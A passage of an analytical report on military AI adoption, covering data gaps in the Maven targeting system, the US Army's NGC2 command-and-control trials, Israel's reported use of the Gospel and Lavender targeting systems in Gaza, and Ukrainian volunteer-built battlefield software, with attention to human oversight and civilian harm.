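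Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that an image-recognition model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, particularly if the images it receives in combat are poorer than those it was trained on. Staff may also check less if they assume that the system has already compared all the sources. The old methods can also lead to errors. When headquarters keep separate copies of a target list in spreadsheets, one copy may not show that a building has moved to the no-strike list, and a shared database could prevent that. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders put the system into practice and how good the human oversight is.

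### Missing data about one's own forces

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that poor access to data limits Maven's wider use more than software does. Their main example is planning air strikes, which normally takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of a day's flying.

Planners spend the early part of those three days choosing and ranking targets, and they fix the list 36 hours before the flights begin. They match each target to a suitable weapon, then find aircraft that can carry it, along with crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. Twelve hours before the first flight, they issue an order that includes details as small as call signs and radio frequencies. A late change can affect the whole plan, since an aircraft moved to another mission may also need a different weapon and tanker.

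Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for unexpected targets, but not enough to handle a few dozen such targets. One of the two researchers watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike targets his staff already knew about.

Parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the armed forces could adapt the companies' methods. Each company has a single, current record of its vehicles, workers and stock, but the Air Force has no equivalent. Suppose a target needs four long-range missiles of one type. The software finds a squadron with two F-35 fighters that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots who are free. It still can't assign the mission if the pilots' qualifications for that missile are recorded only at the squadron, because someone would first have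 to ask the squadron.

The Pentagon has been trying to fix this since at least 2006, when a major defence review called for common data standards. The armed forces have since become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of their own units, but have made little progress with routine records of ammunition, trucks, spare parts and crews. As a result, a headquarters may have better data on an enemy launcher than on the pilot it wants to send against that launcher.

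This conclusion is a forecast of what will prove difficult, because it comes from two planning tasks for which no such system yet exists. The war with Iran provides some support for it. Stanley said that the war had shown the need for a 90-day view of munitions, and that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data. Computing power is another constraint. Mazol named it as one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified information.

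Better data could also shift some control from squadrons to the headquarters that plans the strikes. When a planner calls to ask about the two pilots, the squadron can mention that one of them has flown every night this week. If the pilots' qualifications were in Maven, the planner could assign the mission without calling. The squadron's commander would keep the same formal authority, but might learn of the assignment only when the order arrived.

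## A US Army division rebuilds its command post around shared data

The US Army wants to give its divisions the kind of shared record that air planners still lack. Its Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2) combines data on targets, supplies and airspace for everyone from a soldier with a tablet to a corps commander. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii have been trying prototypes since 2025. NGC2 affects how a whole division shares information and supervises its units, whereas Maven began as a tool for one kind of work.

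### What NGC2 replaces

The Army's older command systems each do one job, such as managing artillery, supplies or airspace, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). A battery that wants to fire through airspace where helicopters are flying may therefore need information from two of them. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes planners who reconcile and reformat spreadsheets by hand, which takes time and introduces errors.

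The war in Ukraine also persuaded the Army that its command posts had to move more often. According to *Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the Army first gave three divisions and part of a fourth a stopgap package of mostly commercial radios, antennas and handheld devices. NGC2, which has four layers, uses some of the same hardware but also changes the software and data storage.

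| Layer | What it does | Army's funding request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data between users by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Provides computers and storage, with or without a link to the cloud | $1,211 million |
| Data | Gives every application a common source of information | $140 million |
| Application | Provides the maps and tools that soldiers use | $215 million |

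The Army calls the data layer the heart of NGC2, but it accounts for only about 4% of the request. Applications publish data to this layer, such as the position of a truck or the number of shells at a battery, and other applications read it from there. NGC2 has more than 40 applications, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Connecting 40 applications directly to one another could take as many as 780 links, while connecting each one to the data layer takes 40.

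Anduril built one version for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin built a competing one for the 25th. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. According to the U.S. Army, Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry carry data between the cloud and devices in the field, and another company, Raft, supplies data-conversion tools and registers of the available data.

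A division in combat may lose its link to the cloud, so some vehicles, called hubs, carry computers that can run the applications locally. Tanks and other vehicles, called spokes, connect to the hubs. In a May 2026 exercise, the main hub was the armoured vehicle of Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander. The Navy rejected a master ship in the 1950s because losing it would have blinded the others. NGC2 reduces that danger by having more than one hub, but each spoke still needs a connection to one of them.

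### New routines and old whiteboards

*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how the 4th Infantry Division now handles a request for artillery fire. A forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the guns, enters the request on a handheld device. The software sends the relevant data to the division artillery's shared map and to the program that manages fire missions. A fire support officer then sends the mission to the guns and can track it to completion on the same system.

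Commanders can also work from moving vehicles, and the division is using NGC2 to make its command posts smaller and harder to detect. Soldiers carry tablets that show friendly forces, vehicles and buildings. Axios found that some also kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use the tablets.

An early version of the software required troops to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to change it so that soldiers log in only once. The Army also lets divisions choose different equipment and applications, since light infantry and tank units work differently, but it wants them all to have access to the same data. Units can keep some of their own ways of working, but they lose control over how they keep their records.

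Army leaders differ on how much else must change. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian told Breaking Defense (2025) that he expected NGC2 to "entirely change the way the Army is going to fight". In July 2026 Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the programme's largest exercise, said that technology speeds up decisions but "does not change how we fight". Ellis said his division would spend another year refining how it fights with the system. If he is right, NGC2 did not have to match the division's habits from the start. But the Army selected the division for the trial, so its use of NGC2 there is weak evidence that soldiers would choose the system.

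The 4th Infantry Division has tested NGC2 heavily, but most of the public evidence comes from exercises built around it. It would be better evidence of adoption if staff used it for ordinary training and reports without a vendor there to help, and stopped using whiteboards.

### One fire request, three reviews

Suppose a company asks for artillery fire on a mortar team in a wood. The battalion checks where its own soldiers are, the brigade decides whether another unit needs the guns more, and the division checks for aircraft overhead. In this invented example, each review takes five minutes and passing the request between headquarters takes no time.

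| Procedure | Wait for approval | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion, brigade and division review in turn | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All three review at once | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Battalion reviews and approves alone | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

If all three headquarters can see the same data but still review the request in turn, at five minutes each, the company waits 15 minutes. The division's staff may read the request in the first minute, but they do not begin their review until the brigade has finished. In practice, shared data might save some retyping or shorten each review. If reviews still take five minutes, the company gets its answer sooner only if the headquarters work at the same time or a commander delegates the authority to approve.

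Shared data make both changes easier. Headquarters can review a request together only if they all have it, and a battalion can safely decide alone only if it can see the aircraft that the division used to check for. But someone still has to change the procedure, and delegation also changes who has the authority to decide.

Simultaneous review can also create more work. Suppose nine battalions each send two requests an hour and reject a third of them at their own review, while the brigades reject none. When the headquarters review in turn, 12 requests an hour reach the division, which is as many as one reviewer can handle at five minutes each. When they review together, the division receives all 18, including the six that the battalions will reject. It needs another reviewer, or requests will pile up.

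A division could instead let battalions approve their own requests while it watches and steps in only to stop a mistake. Many ships' captains supervised the Naval Tactical Data System this way. It is unclear how many headquarters reviewed each request in the 4th Infantry Division's exercises, or whether any of them gave up the right to approve requests.

### What the exercises measured

The 4th Infantry Division first fired live artillery with NGC2 in September 2025, at an exercise called Ivy Sting 1. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* reported that the system worked faster and more reliably than older ones, but the comparison came from the vendor's side. In early 2026 the division went from firing one networked artillery system to six, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*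 (2026). The increase shows that the network could support more artillery, but doesn't show whether it improved decisions.

The largest trial was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 with about 10,000 participants. Ellis later said that the division took less than four minutes to process a target and that the volume of fire had risen by 60%, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*.

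He gave no baseline for either figure. AFCEA presents the 60% as the experience of a command post leader, but Ellis said the man had seen more fire "coming at him", which sounds more like an opposing commander. Ellis credited better targeting and use of data, though the man did not know the cause. An army can also fire more because it has more guns or the enemy is easier to find, and extra fire helps only if it hits the right targets.

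Four minutes is too short for the three consecutive reviews in the example above. The figure could cover one review, several done at once, or only the steps after approval, so it doesn't show whether the division changed its procedure.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the offices developing NGC2, assessed an exercise held in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the testers found progress in the AI applications and in exchanging data with allies. They judged the communications resilient and effective, although the exercise did not push them to full capacity. They left for later a closer look at NGC2 in the conditions where the Army needs it most, specifically how the data layer and the cloud work together when communications are jammed or intermittent, and how well the system survives attack.

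Some of that testing followed in May 2026, when a team playing the enemy attacked the division's networks with hacking and jamming. The Army's goals for the exercise included shortening the time from detection to decision and reducing soldiers' mental load, but Bailey and Walker give no results for either. At Fort Irwin, more than 100 assessors collected data while computers simulated other divisions and added traffic to the network. The simulation team hoped to model effects such as jamming more fully by the next experiment, according to Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*.

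DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) is the best account from outside the Army, based on four days at Fort Irwin and conversations with dozens of soldiers, officials and vendors. Soldiers generally found the live location tracking and certain AI applications useful, but said that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The interviews reveal problems that would not show up in an average processing time, though they are not a controlled test.

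The Army announced at the end of the exercise that NGC2 was ready to expand. GAO did not object to the Army's flexible development approach, but found that the Army had no detailed schedule or full cost estimate for its tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both. The 4th Infantry Division's equipment, software and licences cost more than $1 billion, so at that price 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, not counting the corps or upkeep.

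I Corps, which oversees Army forces across the Pacific, is next to receive NGC2. Its commander, Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, said in October 2026 that equipping the whole corps by the end of fiscal 2027 depended on resources he did not control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army had just awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue work on the data layer.

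### The security memo

In a memo in early September 2025, Gabrielle Chiulli, an official who authorises Army technology for use, wrote that the Army should treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Chiulli thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. She was also concerned about how much any authorised user could access, according to The Defense Post.

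Limiting access matters more when units pool their data. If each system holds only one kind of record, someone who steals a device may learn where the ammunition is but not where the troops are. In a shared system without strict access limits, the same device could reveal both.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, reported that the risks were in an earlier version and that the Army had resolved them. Anduril also said the memo described an outdated state of the programme.

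Army officials have since described code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews for every application, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside the exercises. In one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. That is a good sign, but one detection is not enough to estimate how many intrusions the software would miss. A published retest of the faults in Chiulli's memo would be better evidence that the Army had fixed them.

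### Freedom to act or temptation to interfere

According to the Army's manual, mission command requires competent people, mutual trust and shared understanding. The case for common data rests mostly on shared understanding. If a company commander sees on a tablet that the company beside her has stopped at a destroyed bridge, and she knows what the brigade is trying to achieve, she can change her route without asking anyone. An article in War on the Rocks argues that networks can help units build shared understanding through activities such as rehearsals, which supports decentralised action.

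Matei and Reed argue that detailed reports should go up the chain of command, while subordinates should receive short guidance and only the data they need. They cite research that found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. AI could filter the data for each echelon, giving a platoon leader an analysis of nearby terrain and a brigade's staff a set of options.

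The Fort Irwin exercise offers some support for this side of the argument. Soldiers at the lowest levels valued live location tracking, which they need to act without instructions. The hubs could also let a unit keep working with local data when it loses contact with its superiors. But Matei and Reed rely mainly on doctrine, descriptions of existing systems and a story about a Ukrainian officer, and do not measure whether subordinates with better data make more decisions themselves.

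Matei and Reed also acknowledge the main argument against their view, which is that live information can tempt senior leaders to micromanage tactical decisions. A general who gets hourly reports cannot direct a platoon, but one watching its symbol on a screen can ask within seconds why it has stopped. A lieutenant who expects such calls may start waiting for them, even if he still has the authority to act on his own. Matei and Reed's plan could make this worse, because it sends the most detail to the people with the most power to interfere.

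Experience with the Naval Tactical Data System supports this worry, since some captains took over a console when their ship seemed likely to fire. A division commander whose units are fifty kilometres away may behave differently, but in a crisis he would feel much the same pressure to step in.

Ellis's account of Fort Irwin leaves unclear whether the brigades gained or lost freedom to act. He partly credited the increase in fire to the division "enabling the fires flow", which suggests that his headquarters became more involved in the brigades' artillery. The brigades may have gained freedom if the headquarters supplied targets and ammunition, but they lost some if it also chose which targets they fired at.

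Shackelford and Lilly (2026), in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, argue that leaders and their judgment must remain central to command and control. Both sides could accept this, because they disagree about which leader should decide.

### Pfaff's idea of fit

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI changes who does the thinking in a headquarters. Staff spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. He considers reliability, transparency and past performance insufficient for evaluating software that works with probabilities and often cannot be inspected. A reliable system may still be a poor guide in a particular battle, so he proposes judging the people, data, software and institutions together by how well they fit the environment they operate in.

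He proposes measuring representational, inferential and adaptive fit. These can be understood as whether the system shows what matters, whether its users reach sound conclusions, and whether the users and the software can adjust when conditions change. The missing data in some NGC2 applications would count against representational fit. A four-minute processing time would be little evidence of inferential fit unless someone also checked the targets. Whiteboards might improve adaptive fit if they kept a unit working after its tablets failed.

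Pfaff's notion of fit differs from fit with control practice, which concerns a force's existing habits. A large command post with everyone in one tent may suit its staff well but be poorly suited to a battlefield full of drones. NGC2 could suit that battlefield better because it forces the staff to change. Officers may accept a system partly because it fits their habits, but that fit does not make the system good.

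His approach also makes the mission command dispute less absolute, because the same arrangement could fit an air assault and fail in a pursuit. But the Army would have to define a good fit beforehand, since calling a system a good fit simply because the unit won would be circular. It would still need to measure reliability, because a radio that overheats is no use in the desert, however well the rest of the arrangement fits.

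### Watching what commanders do

The Army could test both sides' predictions at Project Convergence Capstone 7, where Ellis's division is due to use NGC2 again in 2027. It could, for example, run similar battles with two versions of the division commander's display. One would show every platoon live, and the other would show only brigades and battalions unless a subordinate asked for help. The companies would have the same data in both.

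Assessors could record which headquarters approved each fire request, how often subordinates asked permission for things they were already authorized to do, and how often senior officers gave orders directly to small units. They would need to listen to radio traffic as well as read the software's logs, because a general can take over an attack without using the software. They would also need to know how the division behaved with its older systems.

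If common data help subordinates act alone, battalions should approve more requests themselves and ask permission less often, even when the general can see everything. If live detail encourages commanders to interfere, direct orders and requests for permission should rise when the commander has the full display, especially once the battle goes badly. Assessors could then cut the division's link without warning. Companies that had come to rely on instructions would stop and wait, while the others would continue the mission.

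## Machine-generated targets in the Israeli military

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. In the war that followed, the Israeli military used two AI systems to find targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to bomb, and Lavender reportedly estimates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. An officer still had to approve each strike. The military and its critics disagree about how much that officer checked and how much commanders had already decided.

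Most of the detail about machine-generated targets comes from current and former Israeli personnel who withheld their names because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge these claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

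### From data to a target

Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, built much of this software. According to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, Israeli intelligence keeps its material in a single store called "the pool", which includes intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts. Hundreds of algorithms search it. Engineers trained one to search satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said it did a week's work in 30 minutes.

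Gospel combines such results and gives analysts the coordinates of a tunnel, a launcher or another site. If an analyst accepts the recommendation, a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the military's list of targets ready to strike. Gospel's output therefore enters the targeting cycle at the first stage, finding, and people are supposed to check it before anyone approves a strike.

Lavender became public in April 2024 through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. Its sources said engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad. The software identified traits these people shared, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. People familiar with the system told the Post that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone number and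 address could raise a person's score.

A high score could put a man's name on a list of targets. Officers could then enter the name in another program, called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked the man and alerted them when he seemed to have gone home. They estimated how many civilians were in the building, chose a bomb and approved the strike.

### Running out of targets

In earlier wars the Israeli air force hit targets faster than analysts could find them. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine for its November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’* that the air force, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2019 the military created the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people, to produce targets faster with AI.

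Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that Israel had at times found 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new unit produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. He was probably comparing a slow year with a busy week. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, which would have taken more than 100 years to find at 50 a year.

The old method was slow because it involved several checks. Analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate the target. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, had argued in a book published under a pen name that people were a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

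The Post's sources said that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. One source said that by October 2023 about 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs. Two former senior leaders complained that these changes weakened a valued practice of letting even junior analysts take warnings straight to top commanders. They thought this was one reason the Hamas attack surprised Israel.

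Unit 8200's leaders changed how the unit worked to fit the software, so it is a poor example of a force adopting software that suited its existing habits. A real shortage of targets and pressure from above explain the adoption better. Adoption also began in peacetime, so wartime urgency cannot explain why the military built the systems, though it may explain why some units came to rely on them with so little checking.

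### What the officers said

The April 2024 investigation rests on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war. They said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names, chosen at random, by hand and found about 90% of them accurate, and the army approved the lists for general use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. For a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings had no women.

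| Claim | Who supplied it | Has anyone confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No. The military denies that a kill list existed |
| About 10% of its names were wrong | Officers describing the army's internal sample | No |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on each target | One officer, called B. | Partly. Later sources also described checks of sex alone, but most vetting took longer |
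| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different figures | Largely. New York Times reporters verified an order allowing 20 |
| The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders | Several officers | Largely. Four officers told the New York Times the same |

The 37,000 figure was a peak, and B. said the total changed whenever the army raised or lowered the score needed to get on the list. The air force did not strike everyone on the list, so the figure is not a count of people killed.

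The 10% error rate is also hard to apply to the full list. With a sample of 300 names, sampling error puts the true rate between roughly 7% and 13%. The larger problem is that the result depends on Lavender's threshold score at the time and on what the checkers counted as membership of Hamas. The magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, the list contained 33,300 militants, about 3,300 more than that estimate. This is possible if the additional militants belonged to Islamic Jihad and the list omitted almost nobody, but it is more likely that the list was less accurate at its longest.

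The sample may not have covered another kind of error, in which Lavender named a real militant who had given his phone to a son or brother. The officers would hear a man's voice, the check would succeed, and the air force would bomb the wrong man's home. B. said most of the mistakes were of this kind.

Some officers defended the system. One, B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to live with the errors.

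### What the military said

The military described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources in a reply that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said that being listed in the database did not authorise an attack on a person, that analysts had to verify each target independently, and that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender's role in collecting and analysing information a few days later.

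Part of the disagreement may arise because one side is describing the rules and the other what some units did. A directive can require an independent check, and officers under pressure can still skip it, so both accounts could be accurate.

The denial that Lavender predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He does not seem to have named Lavender, but three people familiar with the systems later told the Post that Lavender scored people in this way.

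Other accounts differ on what Lavender is. Citing 16 soldiers and officials, Kingsley (2024) described it in the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. This is closer to the military's description. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* that it also suggests courses of action, which goes beyond what its users told reporters. The name may refer to both a database and the software that scores the people in it.

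### What later reporting added

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some units accepted a person as a militant only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the newspaper that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

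The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said that before the war the military required two pieces of intelligence from human analysts or sources to support a prediction from Lavender, and that it cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any supporting evidence, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

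*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post to argue that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. The Post's evidence supports the view that commanders' choices mattered, but it also includes cases with little or no checking. B.'s account and the longer times can both be true, because his 20 seconds covered only the check of the target's sex, and someone still had to examine the likely civilian harm afterward.

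*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report published in February 2025, used internal company data to show that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI's AI technology nearly 200 times as much as before the attack. The military relied heavily on transcription and translation. An intelligence officer used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to search for conversations in which people gave each other directions. He could then compare these with the military's own systems to find a location.

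Translation and other language software could introduce errors before Gospel or Lavender received the data. One officer told reporters that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said that an Arabic speaker was supposed to check the translations. Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists before the war, and the Post reported that an internal audit found some of the unit's language software missed important slang.

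The military disclosed more about its use of AI in its statement to the Associated Press than in its 2024 reply. It said that analysts used AI-enabled systems to help identify targets and examined the results independently with high-ranking officers. It said of the tools, "They make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy." The earlier denial was about identifying people, and a target can also be a building, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The military gave no error rates with which to test its claim about accuracy.

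### How a threshold decides

Scores produce targets only when somebody chooses a cut-off. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system scores a population and 100 people fall into each of its top three bands. There are 5 non-militants among those who score 90 or more, 20 among those in the 80s and 50 among those in the 70s.

| Lowest score on the list | People listed | Listed by mistake | Share of the list |
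|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 80 | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| 70 | 300 | 75 | 25% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 triples the number of targets but raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 75. If everyone listed is a man, an officer who checks only that the target is male will approve all 75 mistakes. Although the officer approves every strike, the person who chose the cut-off has determined how often he will be wrong.

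B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets in Gaza, it used a lower threshold, and Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data had already included some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, someone had decided who counted as an enemy before Lavender produced any scores.

According to Kingsley, Israel's military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In previous conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five civilian lives and only rarely ten or more.

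| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To treat low-ranking fighters as targets | The military leadership |
| To allow up to 20 civilian deaths per strike | The military leadership |
| The score needed to get on Lavender's list | Not clear; accounts describe intelligence staff using different thresholds but name no post |
| Whom to track to their homes | Sometimes fairly junior officers, according to one source |
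| An ordinary strike | A mid-ranking officer |
| A strike near a school or clinic | A senior commander |
| A strike that endangered more than 100 civilians | Senior generals, or sometimes political leaders |

The leadership therefore delegated the right to approve strikes but set the conditions for approval. It is much less clear who was responsible for the score. An intelligence officer told +972 that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that nobody senior had made it.

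The officer who approved a strike also had limited information. To estimate how many civilians were in a building, the military often divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war. For example, if 40 people used to live in a building and phone use suggests that a quarter of the sector's residents remain, the officer sees an estimate of 10, which is within the limit of 20. The estimate is still 10 if relatives from other districts have taken shelter there and the building actually holds 35. Under a limit of five, the same estimate would have ruled out the strike or required permission from someone more senior.

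The estimate could also be hours old. In November 2023, according to an official, the air force bombed a house where it hoped to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after analysts had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

The Post's sources said that senior officers could not tell from intelligence reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Officers who did not know which targets came from the algorithm could not ask for more evidence about those targets.

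Approving each strike would still satisfy approval mode as defined here. It would often fail the stricter test that John Hawley and his colleagues proposed for Patriot crews, which requires the person approving to think the problem through. According to the sources, officers knew that some of the names were wrong and followed a policy that accepted those errors, so automation bias may not have been the cause.

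A captain who sets Aegis to fire automatically also decides in advance, because an incoming missile may leave him only ten seconds to respond. Most men asleep at home posed no threat that immediate, though a target might leave before the strike. Much of the hurry in Gaza came from superiors. B. recalled them shouting for more targets, and five officers told the New York Times that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day.

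A slower pace would probably have allowed more checking. The Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers in the early days of the war. If each soldier checked names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 15 days. At 20 seconds per person, they would have finished in about 40 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because staff had other duties and several units vetted targets.

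### Did the machine's speed cause the change?

Some of the military's internal critics think automation drove the rise in deaths. Israel struck 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with averages of about 100 to 190 a day in its four previous major operations in Gaza. Without the software, an order to hunt all junior militants would have had much less effect, because analysts working by hand could hardly have found tens of thousands of them in a few weeks.

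The timing suggests that commanders' decisions mattered more at the start. The leadership loosened the rules on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. The military said that it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. The average fell to about 410 a day over the next 30 days. Half of the early targets were what the military called "power targets", a category that included high-rise blocks and public buildings, and Lavender did not select those. The air force was also working through an existing target bank, although Gospel may have helped to fill it.

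In the 2021 war, Israel already had AI systems that produced targets, including one for finding militants, but its limits on civilian deaths were much tighter than in the war that began in October 2023. Producing targets faster did not lead Israel to abandon those limits. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 war lasted only 11 days and Israel had not suffered anything like the October 2023 attack.

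Commanders could also change the results without replacing the software. According to Kingsley, from November 2023 they tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. Officers told +972 that the army later stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure, but they disagreed about when. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved Lavender's lists two weeks into the war.

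On 8 October the military high command ordered that its strikes in Gaza endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total, a limit that might have offset the speed of targeting. At 430 targets a day, it would have allowed an average of just over one civilian per target. The leadership removed the limit two days later. The limit of 20 civilians per strike remained, but it did not cap the total.

The software may still have influenced the first order. Israel's commanders had known since 2021 that they could produce targets quickly, and they might not have authorised strikes on every low-ranking fighter if they had expected to find only a few hundred. Dated records of Lavender's thresholds, the strikes that followed and the officers who approved them would help to separate the software's effect from that of the commanders' decisions. The evidence that the software contributed would be stronger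 if strikes on junior militants jumped each time a new list arrived while the rules stayed the same.

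## Ukraine and China, two forces with a Soviet command tradition

In the Soviet system, senior headquarters planned operations in detail and expected lower units to carry them out. Ukraine inherited Soviet units, officers and equipment when it became independent in 1991. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), modelled their political officers on those of the Soviet Red Army. The two forces have since taken opposite routes to computer-aided command. In Ukraine, volunteers gave soldiers software that the defence ministry later took over. In China, the push comes from Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces. According to RAND (2026), he has given top priority to "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its operations and strategy.

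Ukraine has been at war since 2014, whereas China has not fought a major war since 1979. The evidence on Ukraine therefore comes mostly from use in battle, and the evidence on China from official writing, purchases and laboratory experiments.

### Maps on donated tablets

When fighting began in eastern Ukraine, a volunteer group called Army SOS was delivering equipment to the front. Soldiers told the volunteers that they had only Soviet maps from the 1980s that showed fields where villages now stood, according to an Al Jazeera report reposted by Global Village Space. The group asked programmers in Kyiv to put satellite maps and Ukrainian military data on tablets and phones. Soldiers then asked for more functions, and the software became Kropyva ("nettle"), which shows troops where they are and calculates artillery fire.

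The need was urgent. Russian artillery could hit a position within fifteen minutes of finding it and caused 80% of Ukrainian losses in this period, according to a blog post by xxtomcooperxx, *….and now something entirely different…*. After years of underfunding, the defence ministry was ready to accept help from volunteers, according to the same post.

Another volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, started Delta in 2016 as a digital map of enemy troops and equipment. According to the blog post *No Western artillery system is as capable* (Isegoria, 2022), a third volunteer team built GIS Arta, which matches targets to guns.

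These groups bypassed the army's supply system. The company UnderDefense says it has given units 434 tablets with Kropyva, some from foreign donors and some bought with money it raised. Army SOS also raised money for 100 command sets, which show the information from front-line tablets on a large screen. By then entire brigades had used Kropyva to bring reconnaissance, control and artillery together in one command centre, according to Militarnyi's *Volunteers to provide 100 Kropyva command and control systems*.

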